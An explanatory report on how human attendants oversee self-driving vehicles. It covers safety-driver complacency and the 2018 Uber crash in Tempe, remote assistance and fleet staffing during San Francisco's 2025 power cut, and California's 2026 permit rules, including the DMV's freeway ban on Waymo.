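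### How a better machine can make a worse pair

The system and its attendant produce harm together, at a rate that depends on both:

**harm rate = rate at which help is needed × probability that the attendant fails**

Suppose an early test car needs help once every 100 miles. Its safety driver is busy and alert, and fails to take over in time once in every 10,000 times. Over a million miles, the car needs help 10,000 times, and one of those times ends in harm.

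After a year of work, the car needs help only once every 10,000 miles, but the safety driver has become bored and now fails to take over in time once in 50 times. Over a million miles, the car needs help 100 times, and two of those occasions end in harm. That is twice as much harm per mile as a year earlier, even though the car needs help a hundredth as often.

| Car | Times it needs help per million miles | Attendant fails | Harms per million miles |
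| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 10,000 | 1 time in 10,000 | 1 |
| Improved | 100 | 1 time in 50 | 2 |
| Much better | 1 | 1 time in 2 | 0.5 |

These numbers are invented, and no experiment has measured how fast a safety driver's failure rate climbs as the car improves. Still, if a car needs help a hundred times less often, the car and driver together become safer only if the driver's failure rate rises less than a hundredfold. In the example, the driver would have to fail less than 1 time in 100.

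The last row of the table shows why the problem is temporary. Once a car needs help less than once in a million miles, the car and attendant together cause less than one harm per million miles, even if the attendant never takes over. But a staged release first has to pass through the most dangerous period, in the middle, when the car is good enough that people stop watching but still needs their help.

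The formula counts every failure by the attendant as a harm, which is too pessimistic because an unnoticed error on an empty road usually hurts nobody. The comparison between the two cars stays the same if the same share of failures is harmless for both. It would change if the improved car's remaining errors were milder or worse. They could be worse because engineers tend to fix common, well-understood errors first, and the remaining ones may be too strange for the attendant to recognise in time.

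It also helps to calculate the rate separately for errors with and without a takeover request. Suppose that, of the improved car's 100 errors per million miles, 90 produce a request and the attendant misses one in 1,000 of these. The other 10 are silent, meaning they produce no request, and the attendant misses one in 5. The errors with a request cause 0.09 harms per million miles, and the silent errors cause 2. Halving the number of silent errors would nearly halve the harm, while a louder chime would do almost nothing.

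Developers often report how rarely their cars need human help, but that is only the first factor in the formula. Before moving its cars to a later stage, a company should also know the second, which is how likely its attendants are to take over in time. It can find this out only by checking what they were doing while the cars didn't need help.

### The crash in Tempe

A self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, on the night of 18 March 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and the account below follows its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

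The car, a modified Volvo with one safety driver on board, had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was on its second lap of a fixed test route. Uber required the driver to watch the road, keep her hands just above the steering wheel and her foot above the brake, and step in to prevent collisions. She was streaming a television show on her phone, which lay at the bottom of the centre console. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk.

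| Seconds before impact | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| About 6 | The safety driver looks down |
| 5.6 | The radar detects Herzberg; the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification alternates between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The system classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | The system classifies her as "other", partly in the car's path, and plans to steer around her |
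| 1.2 | The system classifies her as a bicycle fully in the car's path; steering around her is no longer possible, and a one-second delay begins |
| About 1 | The safety driver looks up |
| 0.2 | The delay ends; an alert sounds and the car begins a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The safety driver turns the steering wheel |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

Two design choices explain most of the software's part in the collision. First, whenever the system reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it kept treating a person walking across the road as if she were standing still or travelling along the next lane. Second, when it detected an emergency, it waited one second before braking, because Uber worried about violent stops for false alarms. If hard braking could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the car only slowed gently. Uber had also switched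 off Volvo's own automatic emergency braking during tests.

The safety driver was supposed to intervene in emergencies, but the system did not signal her when the one-second delay began. It alerted her only 0.2 seconds before impact. The fastest average takeover time in the meta-analysis is 0.69 seconds, for volunteers in an experiment, so nobody could have used that alert. In practice, this was an error without a takeover request, and only someone already watching the road could have caught it.

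The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. A rough calculation supports this. The car was about 243 feet from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the collision, and Tempe police estimated that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road. A driver who began reacting to Herzberg at that moment and was braking fully 1.6 seconds later would have stopped about 65 feet short of her. If the driver had instead taken 2.7 seconds, the average in the meta-analysis, the car would have reached her at about 15 mph.

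The investigators ruled out fatigue, impairment and inexperience in the safety driver, whom Arizona later prosecuted. They gave the probable cause of the crash as her failure to monitor the road "because she was visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone". They also called such distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. If such distraction is typical, Uber should have planned for it, and most of the report's criticism of the company is that it didn't.

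Uber had a camera pointed at the safety driver but rarely reviewed the footage of earlier trips. Fortune (2019) reported that the company had cut its crews from two people to one within the five months before the crash, while General Motors' Cruise used two. Fortune also reported that the unit running the tests had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan. A tablet computer had simplified the monitoring job, which made a crew of one look reasonable. The investigators found that removing the second person gave the remaining one more to do and took away a safeguard.

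After the crash, Uber put a second person back in the car, began monitoring the operator's attention in real time, and allowed Volvo's emergency braking to work during tests. It also told investigators that its new software would have identified Herzberg and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The new software would probably have saved her without human help. The other measures deal with the errors it still makes.

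### Ways to keep the attendant ready

**Monitoring the attendant.** A camera that tracks the eyes can warn a driver who looks away for more than a few seconds. In Tempe, a real-time warning could have alerted the safety driver many times, because she glanced at her phone throughout the trip. The footage of her did not help because nobody was watching it. The NTSB wrote that live monitoring, which Uber had only just introduced, together with a second operator, "begins to address" the problem. Cameras measure only where the eyes point, so they can miss a driver who is looking at the road but thinking about something else.

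Companies should limit safety drivers' hours to prevent fatigue, but the driver in the Tempe crash was not fatigued, and the crash happened 19 minutes into automated driving. Bainbridge's half-hour figure suggests that, to stay attentive, safety drivers would have to switch to manual driving or another task several times an hour. Laboratory watch-keeping is duller than city driving, so the right interval may be longer than half an hour. A company could find it by plotting its drivers' glances away from the road against the time since their last break.

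A second operator can catch errors that the first misses. If each misses one error in 50 and their lapses are independent, both will miss only one error in 2,500. In the example above, that would cut the improved car's harm rate from 2 to 0.04 per million miles. Real lapses are not independent, because the same dull route bores both operators and each may rely on the other. If one lapse in ten is shared, the pair will miss about one error in 500, and the harm rate will be at least 0.2 per million miles. This is still a large improvement, but it requires paying a second salary.

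**Training and practice.** The one-second gain between a first and a second takeover is among the larger effects in the meta-analysis, and Zhang and colleagues recommend preparing and training drivers over inventing new kinds of takeover request. The takeovers were close together, so the result doesn't show how long the benefit lasts. Training also would not have fixed the problem in Tempe, where the safety driver knew how to operate the system. *Regulating Automated Vehicles with Human Drivers* (2021) proposes that regulators hold test cars to SAE's J3018, a safety standard for road testing. This would at least make the company responsible for how it runs its crews, whatever automation level it claims for its software.

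In experiments that directly compared drivers who were holding a device with drivers who were not, holding one added an average of 1.33 seconds to the time they needed to take over. The researchers suggest that drivers should not use handheld devices if an urgent takeover is possible, and that a screen mounted in the car could be safer. A carmaker can partly enforce this by showing films and messages only on the car's display, which the system can switch off when it issues a takeover request.

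UN Regulation 157, the international rule for automated lane keeping, requires the car to bring itself to a stop if the driver does not respond to a takeover request. Except in a severe failure, the car must wait at least ten seconds after the request before it starts this manoeuvre. It must also keep checking that the driver is available, for instance from eye or head movements.

The evidence suggests that ten seconds is enough for typical drivers to take over. Zhang and colleagues cite one earlier review that considered ten seconds adequate and another that found less than seven too short for a fully distracted driver. The slowest of Eriksson and Stanton's participants took longer than ten seconds, although some would presumably have responded faster if the car's warnings had become more urgent. If a driver doesn't respond at all, the car stops automatically. The driver's failure to respond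 then causes harm only if the stop goes wrong, for example because a truck hits the stationary car from behind.

Ten seconds' warning is harder to provide at higher speeds. The regulation originally limited automated driving to 60 km/h, and a car at that speed travels about 170 metres in ten seconds. It now allows 130 km/h and automated lane changes, according to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026). At 130 km/h, a car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds, twice the 180-metre range of the long-range radar on Uber's test car. A car that meets something unexpected at that speed therefore has to brake or swerve by itself, and the ten seconds are useful mainly for limits it can foresee.

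### What happened to Level 3 cars

Carmakers have sold this arrangement in Level 3 cars, but by late 2026 the two German companies best known for them, Mercedes-Benz and BMW, had stopped offering it on their new flagship models. Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft* reported on 12 November 2026 that both were dropping Level 3 for the time being. Stellantis had shelved its Level 3 programme in 2025, before any customer could use it.

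BMW sold its Personal Pilot L3 as an option on some versions of the 7 Series from 2024 to mid-2026. The system worked only in slow traffic on approved stretches of German motorway, at up to 60 km/h, according to Auto.cz's *BMW udělalo krok zpět od autonomní jízdy levelu 3*. It cost the equivalent of about 146,000 Czech koruna, or roughly 6,000 euros. The facelifted 7 Series does not have it, which *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) attributes to weak demand.

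Mercedes-Benz brought Drive Pilot to the United States in 2023. Jacobs reports in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* that it worked on certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight, at up to 40 mph. Customers had to buy the hardware and then pay $2,500 a year. The company ended its contract with Luminar, which supplied the laser sensors and later went bankrupt. A Mercedes spokesman told The Verge that the company didn't want to offer a system with so little benefit to customers, and that it expected a much more useful one within two or three years.

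Neither company blamed drivers who failed to take over, but the takeover problem still added to the cost. A Level 3 car has to keep driving safely until a distracted person is ready, and it has to cope if that person never responds. Drive Pilot had backup steering, brakes, power supply and some duplicate sensors for this purpose. The six carmakers' principles require the same sensing at Level 3 as at Level 4, except that a Level 3 car doesn't have to find a safe place to stop. A manufacturer therefore pays for much of what a driverless car needs, even though a Level 3 car still needs a driver.

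Liability adds to the expense, since the manufacturer may be held responsible for a crash that happens while the system is driving. Fleetpoint's *BMW and Mercedes are pausing eyes-off Level 3 autonomy* puts the development cost of a Level 3 system at up to $1.5 billion, about double that of Level 2, and lists the handover among the technical obstacles. Most accounts give more weight to the narrow operating domain than to the handover, but the two are hard to separate because low speed and good weather also make a handover manageable.

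Both companies have moved to Level 2 systems that do more of the driving. Mercedes will let selected Californian customers try hands-free highway driving at up to 85 mph from December 2026. DeMattia reports in *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* that the rest of the country will get it in spring 2027. The company needs no state permit for this. World Journal reports in *時速85英里 12月起賓士擴大放雙手自駕 駕駛須負全責* that Mercedes still holds a California permit that limits its Level 3 system to 40 mph in daylight and good weather.

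The change avoids the ten-second handover but relies on constant attention, which people are bad at sustaining. A driver at 85 mph has to notice errors the system doesn't warn about and correct them within a second or two. Level 2 drivers were faster in the experiments, at 1.62 seconds against 2.15, but that difference is small compared with the roughly five seconds the safety driver in Tempe spent looking away just before the crash. The commercial record does not show that supervised driving at 85 mph is safer than a Level 3 traffic-jam system at 40 mph.

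Other manufacturers are continuing with Level 3. *Volkswagen's Level 3 Debuts On Two Cars The West Will Never See* (Carscoops, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Volkswagen's first such system is on two models that Western customers cannot buy. BMW is still developing its own and has pointed to rapid progress in China. *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* (Walford, 2026) reports that General Motors plans to introduce an eyes-off system on the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ and extend it to its full-size SUVs and pickups. General Motors has given no date for the wider rollout.

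## Remote attendants and one person overseeing many systems

A safety driver watches one car and often has nothing to do. If a company moves its attendants to an operations centre, a small staff can serve a whole fleet, and boredom matters less because workers connect to a car only when it needs help. But they don't see the car's surroundings until the request arrives, and many cars may need help at once.

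### Remote driving and remote assistance

The California DMV approved new rules for self-driving vehicles on 28 April 2026 (Zhou 2026, *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*). The adopted text, the DMV's *Order to Adopt*, distinguishes remote drivers from remote assistants. A remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates the vehicle in real time. A remote assistant gives the vehicle information or advice, and may set it a new goal or tell it to bring itself to a safe state, but does not drive it.

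Suppose a robotaxi stops behind a delivery van that is blocking the lane. A remote driver would watch the video and steer around the van. A remote assistant would suggest a path around it, and the car's software would check that path against sensor data before following it.

Only a remote driver can serve as the fallback. A remote assistant can trigger a fallback, but the car has to carry it out. California does not let a driverless test car depend on either, because the manufacturer must certify that the car meets the definition of Level 4 or 5, which means it can reach a safe state without human help.

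A waiting car therefore has to stay safe even if nobody answers. Aurora designs its driverless trucks to make a safe manoeuvre in that case, such as pulling off the freeway (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Aurora's response was one of seven replies to Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts, who had asked self-driving companies about their remote staff. Motional's cars typically stop first, then request help. Waymo's software keeps control while it waits, and the company says the software resolves the vast majority of its requests before a human answers.

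Some companies also keep limited remote driving as a backup. Tesla wrote in its reply to the senator that its staff can remotely drive a car at up to 10 mph as a last resort. Waymo has a tool that moves a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 it had used the tool only in training.

Delay on the data link matters far more for remote driving than for advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time a car travels more than nine metres at 70 mph and 1.3 metres at 10 mph. Waymo's typical one-way delay is 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those abroad, and the senator's staff see the longer delay as a drawback of overseas centres. For remote advice, the extra tenth of a second makes little difference, because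 an assistant needs seconds to look at the scene and answer.

Wrong advice is a more serious problem. All seven companies told Senator Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous suggestions. But according to Markey's office, the NTSB found that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant when it illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there, but it is much less able to reject a wrong answer to a question its own software could not settle, such as whether a bus is still loading children.

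### What California and Germany require

California asks more of remote drivers than of remote assistants.

| Requirement | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driving licence | Valid for the past three years, with limits on past violations, injury crashes and drink-driving | Valid |
| Individual state permit | Yes | No |
| Training | Certification for each type of driving task | Certification for each type of request |
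| Fatigue | The company describes how it assesses and reduces the risk | No specific rule |
| Staffing | The company describes how it assigns people | The company describes how it assigns requests and works out how many people it needs |

Remote staff in both jobs must be able to immobilise a car and bring it to a controlled stop in its current path. This may leave the car in a traffic lane, which would not normally meet Smith's proposed minimum for a safe state.

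Since 1 July 2026, the rules have also required a company that applies to test light driverless vehicles, or to renew or change its permit, to certify that a police officer or firefighter can reach its remote staff within 30 seconds. The officer can call a dedicated telephone line or speak through the car, and the person who answers must know that car's situation. If officials order vehicles out of an area, the company has two minutes to pass the instruction to its fleet. California DMV's *Express Terms* (2025), a draft of the companion rules for commercial deployment, applied the same qualification and training requirements to remote staff for deployed vehicles.

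The 30-second limit does not cover requests from the cars. A company's safety case, the structured argument that its system is acceptably safe, must describe its response times and its average and maximum data delays, but the rules limit neither. A company could answer every call from the fire department in 20 seconds while a hundred cars wait ten minutes for an assistant. The California DMV's marked-up draft, *Express Terms* (2026), contains wording on response time and on the number and location of staff who deal with stopped vehicles. The adopted text mentions only the staff's roles and responsibilities.

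Germany created the legal role of "technical supervisor" in 2021, when it amended its Road Traffic Act to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas. The supervisor is a person who can deactivate such a vehicle from outside and approve manoeuvres for it. If a broken-down truck blocks the road and the vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must go to a safe state, propose a way around the truck and send the supervisor enough data to decide whether to approve it. The vehicle must not carry out any manoeuvre that would endanger people, even if the supervisor approves it. It must also go to a safe state if it loses the connection.

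The technical supervisor is closer to California's remote assistant than to its remote driver, because the vehicle does the driving. The German Act gives the supervisor personal duties, such as contacting the passengers without delay when the vehicle goes to a safe state, while California mostly regulates the company's procedures. A personal duty makes it clearer who should have acted, but it doesn't help a supervisor who receives fifty proposals at once. The Act also doesn't define "without delay" in seconds.

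### What Waymo told the Senate

At a Senate hearing on 4 February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, disclosed that some of the company's remote assistants work in the Philippines. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Senator Markey had sent his questions to the companies the day before.

In its written reply of 17 February, Waymo said it had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of over 3,000 vehicles. About half worked in Arizona and Michigan and half in two Philippine cities. Only American staff handled collisions and dealt with the police. Waymo published the same totals in *Advice, Not Control* (2026).

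Waymo declined to give its ratio of staff to vehicles, which it considers confidential, but its totals come to one assistant for about 43 vehicles. This ratio overstates the workload because some of the cars are parked or charging. Waymo's cars drove over four million miles a week. If they averaged 15 mph, about 1,600 were moving at a typical moment, or 23 for each assistant. At 20 mph, there would be 17 moving cars for each assistant.

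The totals also limit how much help the cars can have received. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week. Even if they never paused between requests, they could give each of the 400,000 weekly rides an average of no more than 106 seconds of attention.

The number of requests is still unknown. All seven companies in the investigation refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene, according to the report published on 31 March (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Motional did reveal that help with unusual static obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%, so the type of help changed, but the total could have risen or fallen.

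Markey's staff also object that the assistants in the Philippines hold Philippine driving licences rather than American ones. Waymo replies that it trains them on local road rules and tests them for each task. California's rules require assistants to hold "a valid driver's license" but do not specify which country must issue it. A comparison of error rates at the Philippine and American centres would be better evidence than the licences, but Waymo's reply did not include one.

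Working conditions vary between companies too. May Mobility gives its assistants a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work, while Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts with lunch and other breaks. Neither company published data on how assistants' accuracy changes over a shift.

### How many attendants a fleet needs

Suppose a company runs 1,000 cars and each needs two minutes of help an hour. Together they need 2,000 minutes an hour. One attendant can provide 60, so about 33 attendants are busy on average.

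Two minutes an hour is 3.3% of the time, which is within the range Cruise disclosed before General Motors closed its robotaxi business. In November 2023, Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wrote that its cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time in complex urban areas. The company said a car started a session about every four to five miles. Vogt added that many sessions were quick confirmations and that the car resolved some by itself. The company also said it had one attendant for every 15 to 20 cars, a ratio that would mean 50 to 67 attendants for 1,000 cars.

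A company needs more than 33 attendants because requests arrive unevenly. At some moments 25 cars need help and at others 42, and attendants can't use idle time from a quiet moment in a busy one. The table shows the result of a standard queueing calculation, which assumes that requests arrive independently and take 30 seconds each on average, and that attendants answer them in the order they arrive.

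| Attendants on duty | Requests that have to wait | Average wait over all requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 34 | 87% | 39 seconds |
| 36 | 55% | 6 seconds |
| 40 | 19% | 1 second |
| 45 | 4% | 0.1 seconds |

A few extra attendants greatly reduce waiting. With 34 attendants, almost every request has to wait. With 45, nearly all requests are answered immediately, although a quarter of the staff are idle at a typical moment. An operator might therefore conclude that 45 attendants are plenty.

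That conclusion depends on the requests being independent, meaning that one car needing help makes it no more likely that another does. But cars in one city run the same software and share the same weather, traffic signals and mobile network. If the requests were independent, the number of cars needing help would almost never exceed 60, but one power cut can push it far higher.

If demand rises tenfold, each car drives for one minute, needs 30 seconds of help, and repeats the cycle. The company would need about 333 attendants to answer immediately. With 45 on duty, it can handle 90 requests a minute. If cars stand still until they get an answer, the system settles with about 90 cars moving, 45 receiving help and 865 waiting, each for nearly ten minutes.

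The stopped cars can make the surge worse by blocking other cars from the same fleet, which then need help getting around them. Attendants may also need longer for each request if the street is crowded.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a large power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic signals across much of the city. Waymo's cars were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, which is the normal rule for human drivers. But they sometimes also requested confirmation from a remote assistant before crossing.

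Waymo wrote a few days later that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. Confirmation requests had spiked and formed a backlog, and some cars had waited so long that they added to the congestion. Cars stood at intersections, some with their hazard lights on, while other drivers tried to get around them. The company suspended its service that evening, told cars to pull over, and returned them to its depots in groups.

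Each request was reasonable on its own. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and a car that waits a few seconds at one broken signal does little harm. The shortage of attendants arose because hundreds of cars requested confirmation at hundreds of signals at once.

Waymo responded mainly by reducing the number of requests. It said it would give its cars information about regional power cuts so they could cross dark intersections more decisively. It also promised to revise its emergency plans and continue training first responders. In the example with 1,000 cars, the same 45 attendants could keep up with the tenfold surge only if the software handled about 87% of the requests itself, and even then they would have no spare capacity.

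Fewer confirmations also mean fewer human checks at intersections that confuse human drivers too. The change improves safety only if the software crosses dark intersections well enough without help. Waymo can check this by comparing the software's decisions in past requests with the assistants' answers. The change also covers only power cuts, and a flood or an earthquake could cause a different kind of surge in requests.

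Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, said in its reply to the senator that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and can bring in more of them, transfer work to another centre or make fewer robotaxis available. Reducing the number of new rides works well when demand for remote help builds over an hour. It does less in a sudden power cut, because the cars are already on the road and some have passengers.

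### What a rule should measure

A yearly average can hide long waits at peak demand. Suppose a fleet of cars makes a million requests in a year. Attendants answer 995,000 of them in five seconds each, but 5,000 requests during a power cut take ten minutes each. The yearly average is eight seconds, and the company can truthfully report answering 99% of requests within five. A regulator should ask for response times in the worst hour, measured from the car's request to a usable answer, and should include cars that stopped waiting or resolved the problem without help.

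A company could get this figure without waiting for a disaster by running a drill in which simulated cars send requests at ten times the usual rate to whichever staff are on duty. The drill should be unannounced and include a weekend night, because a company that knows the date in advance can bring in extra people.

**Loss of connection.** California requires driverless test cars to have a redundant communications network, and companies must describe what happens if the link fails or gets worse. A rule should also require them to record how often cars lose contact, for how long, and where they stop. Waymo designs its cars to keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over. This is sensible for one car with a bad signal, but if a mobile network fails across a district, hundreds of cars may look for a place at the same time. The drill should include cutting the connection to many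 cars at once.

**Harm while waiting.** A car can do more harm in one minute across a fire station entrance, where it may cause a death, than in ten minutes in a parking space, where it inconveniences its passenger. Companies should report how many minutes their cars spend stopped in active lanes, how often they obstruct emergency vehicles, and how many people hit or swerve around them. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announced that manufacturers must now report vehicle immobilisations. These reports will be more useful if they also give each car's position and how long it stood there.

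A regulator could combine these measurements to set a limit on fleet size. If a drill shows that 45 attendants can keep 600 cars from blocking traffic in a surge but not 1,000, the company can run 600, hire more attendants, or improve the software until its cars need less help. The DMV's new powers let it limit fleet size when public safety requires it.

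## How vehicle permits move up and down between stages

California's power to limit the size of a robotaxi fleet is part of a larger set of rules on when a self-driving vehicle may run without a human on board. The state issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing with nobody at the wheel, and deployment, which includes selling rides or carrying freight for a fee. A company that wants to run driverless vehicles must get the permits in that order, and the DMV can withdraw any of them in whole or in part.

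Two California DMV regulations adopted in April 2026 contain the details. *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* covers both kinds of testing, and *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* covers the deployment that follows. The table shows the minimum requirements for vehicles designed to run without a driver.

| | Testing with a safety driver | Driverless testing | Driverless deployment |
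| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Road miles needed first, light vehicles | None | 50,000 with a safety driver | Another 50,000 without one |
| Road miles needed first, heavy trucks | None | 500,000 with a safety driver, at least 100,000 of them in California | Another 500,000 without one, at least 100,000 of them in California |
| Paying customers | No | No | Yes |
| Length of the permit | Two years, renewable | Two years, renewable | No expiry date |

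A company therefore needs at least 100,000 test miles to deploy driverless cars. For driverless heavy trucks, it needs a million, of which 200,000 must be in California.

### Testing with a safety driver

Before putting its vehicles on public roads, a company must test them under controlled conditions that resemble each intended operating domain and decide for itself that they are safe enough. It then applies to the DMV with a list of its vehicles and their software versions, a description of its training for safety drivers, and proof that it can pay $5 million in damages.

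The company must also describe its safety case. The rules list 14 subjects, from hardware and software testing to what happens after a crash. At this stage a company can leave out four of them: the operating domain, remote staff, dealings with police and firefighters, and misuse by passengers. For several of the others, the rules list only what the description "may include", so two companies could submit very different amounts of detail. The DMV can consult outside experts on the safety case. It has ten business days to tell the company whether the application is complete, but no deadline for judging the contents.

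The state issues a personal permit to each safety driver. Applicants need three years with a valid licence, no more than one violation point, no at-fault injury crash, and ten years without a drink-driving conviction. Safety drivers must sit in the driver's seat, watch the road and be able to take over immediately. The company has to match a driver's experience with the system to the system's maturity. The rules don't require a second crew member or live monitoring of the driver's attention, both of which Uber added after the crash in Tempe. Limits on working hours apply only to safety drivers in heavy trucks.

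With this permit, a company can carry members of the public, but only if nobody pays for the ride.

### Driverless testing

The miles with a safety driver must cover the whole operating domain. Heavy trucks must also have driven in all the conditions they will run in, so a company that wants its trucks to drive through winter fog has to test them in fog. The company can drive up to 400,000 of its 500,000 miles outside California if it gives the DMV the same reports on those miles.

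Companies can drive the required miles quickly. Fifty cars that each drive 100 miles a day reach 50,000 miles in ten days, and 20 trucks that each drive 500 miles a day reach 500,000 miles in 50 days. The thresholds keep out companies without a working fleet, but they are far too low to show that fatal crashes are rare.

The DMV also looks at what happened during those miles. The company reports its collisions, hard braking and system failures over the past year. It must report a system failure whenever the safety driver took over because a malfunction kept the system from driving reliably, even if a simulation suggests that nothing bad would have happened without the takeover. But the company decides what counts as a malfunction. For example, a safety driver might grab the wheel because the car is driving into a closed lane. If no part has broken and the car hasn't requested a takeover,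 the company might not count the event, even though nobody will catch this kind of error once the driver is gone.

The company submits its Level 4 or 5 certification and an explanation of how the vehicle reaches a safe state. It also has to tell local authorities which roads it will use, at what times and with how many vehicles, but it doesn't need their consent.

If the DMV approves, the vehicles can drive in the approved domain with nobody at the wheel and can carry passengers free of charge. The company must keep its safety-driver permit valid while it holds the driverless one, so it can always legally put safety drivers back in the vehicles.

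### Deployment

A company that applies to deploy driverless cars must have driven 50,000 miles without a safety driver. A Level 3 car still needs an attendant after its release, so its maker can skip driverless testing and apply after 50,000 miles with a safety driver. Every applicant submits its test data and a description of its safety case, and certifies that the vehicles are designed so that they can't drive themselves outside the approved domain.

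The DMV must approve a complete application if the company's testing satisfies it that the system does not pose an "unreasonable risk" of death or injury. The earlier text required the vehicles to be "safe to operate". The new wording is more realistic because no vehicle is free of risk, but the rules don't specify how much risk is unreasonable or which human drivers the DMV should compare the system with. Before approving an application for driverless vehicles, the DMV must also publish a notice and wait 30 days.

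Robotaxi companies also need permission from the state's utilities commission, whose requirements are unchanged by the DMV's new rules, according to Inside Global Tech. In March 2024, the commission allowed Waymo to drive at up to 65 mph in parts of Los Angeles and the Bay Area, including on highways. The Verge's *California gives Waymo the green light to expand robotaxi operations* reports that the commission rejected Los Angeles's request for hearings on disputed facts because it saw no factual dispute that hearings would resolve. Waymo said at the time that it had no immediate plans to use highways, and it did not offer highway rides to paying riders until 20 months later.

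Waymo also waited before expanding into the larger territory that the DMV approved in November 2025. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* reported that the company had announced no timetable for the new areas and still needed the utilities commission's approval for San Diego. Engadget dates the expansion across San Diego, Sacramento and the Bay Area to August 2026. In both cases, the permit set an upper limit, and the company decided when to expand within it.

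### Changes within a stage

A company that already has a deployment permit must apply again before it makes any of seven changes:

- a different automation level
- a new type of road
- a top speed more than 15 mph higher
- a new geographic area
- different days or hours of operation
- the removal of a restriction, such as one on driving in fog
- a new make or model of vehicle

Each application requires an updated safety case and 25,000 test miles for light vehicles or 250,000 for heavy trucks. The company can drive those miles with or without a safety driver.

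The DMV's list of changes that need a new approval doesn't include fleet size, so a company can grow from 100 cars to 1,000 without one. But a larger fleet exposes more people to the same fault and can overwhelm the remote staff, as Waymo's did during the San Francisco power cut. The DMV can reduce a fleet after something goes wrong.

New software is not on the list either, though an update can change overnight how every car in a fleet drives. Requiring 25,000 test miles for each update would delay urgent repairs, which is a good reason to leave routine ones off the list. A regulator could instead ask for a short notice of what each update changes and require new testing only for major revisions.

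The mileage rule may also encourage companies to combine several changes in one application. The text does not specify whether miles driven for one application count towards the next. If they don't, a company that applies separately for freeways, a new city and a new vehicle has to drive 75,000 miles, while one that applies for all three together has to drive only 25,000. Combining the changes makes it harder to find out which one caused a later problem.

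### How the DMV takes permission away

California's earlier rules for deployed vehicles let the DMV suspend or revoke a permit. In October 2023, after a Cruise robotaxi struck a pedestrian and dragged her 20 feet, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, which took all its driverless cars off the state's roads. The 2026 rules also let the DMV impose narrower restrictions by reducing the number of vehicles, the hours or the operating domain, or by requiring a safety driver on board.

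The DMV must normally give a company 30 days' written notice before it restricts, suspends or revokes a deployment permit. If the company requests a hearing within ten days, the DMV must hold it before the order takes effect.

The DMV can skip the notice if it finds an "imminent hazard", which the rules define as an operating condition with a substantial likelihood of severe injury if the vehicles keep running until an investigation is complete. The company can request a hearing within five days of receiving the order, and the DMV must hold the hearing within 21 days of the request, but the order stays in force in the meantime. If the order suspends the permit, the company has to show at the hearing why the suspension should end. The DMV's director or an employee the director appoints runs the hearing, so the department decides challenges to its own orders.

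To get a restriction lifted, the company submits data on how it has fixed the problem. Once the DMV is satisfied, it must lift the restriction. The rules don't require the company to repeat the earlier stages or drive a set number of miles first.

### How Waymo lost the freeways

The table of Waymo's year on the freeways draws on CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* and an Associated Press report in The Straits Times, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The fleet size in the recall and the date of the return come from Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), a republished news article.

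| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| November 2025 | Waymo opens freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix |
| May 2026 | Waymo adds Miami; cars enter closed freeway lanes in the Bay Area on 18 May; Waymo pauses all freeway rides |
| June 2026 | Waymo recalls 3,871 vehicles to change their software |
| July 2026 | Waymo starts to return to freeways, beginning in Phoenix on 29 July |
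| September 2026 | Waymo adds freeways in Austin |
| 5 November 2026 | Three cars enter a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, California |
| 6 November 2026 | A car tries to pass police vehicles that are holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco |
| 11 November 2026 | The DMV bars Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways |
| 17 November 2026 | The order becomes public |

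In its June recall report to federal regulators, Waymo described more than a dozen incursions into closed freeway work zones, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). Waymo said the software may have either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. In the second case, the car could have seen the cones and driven past them anyway.

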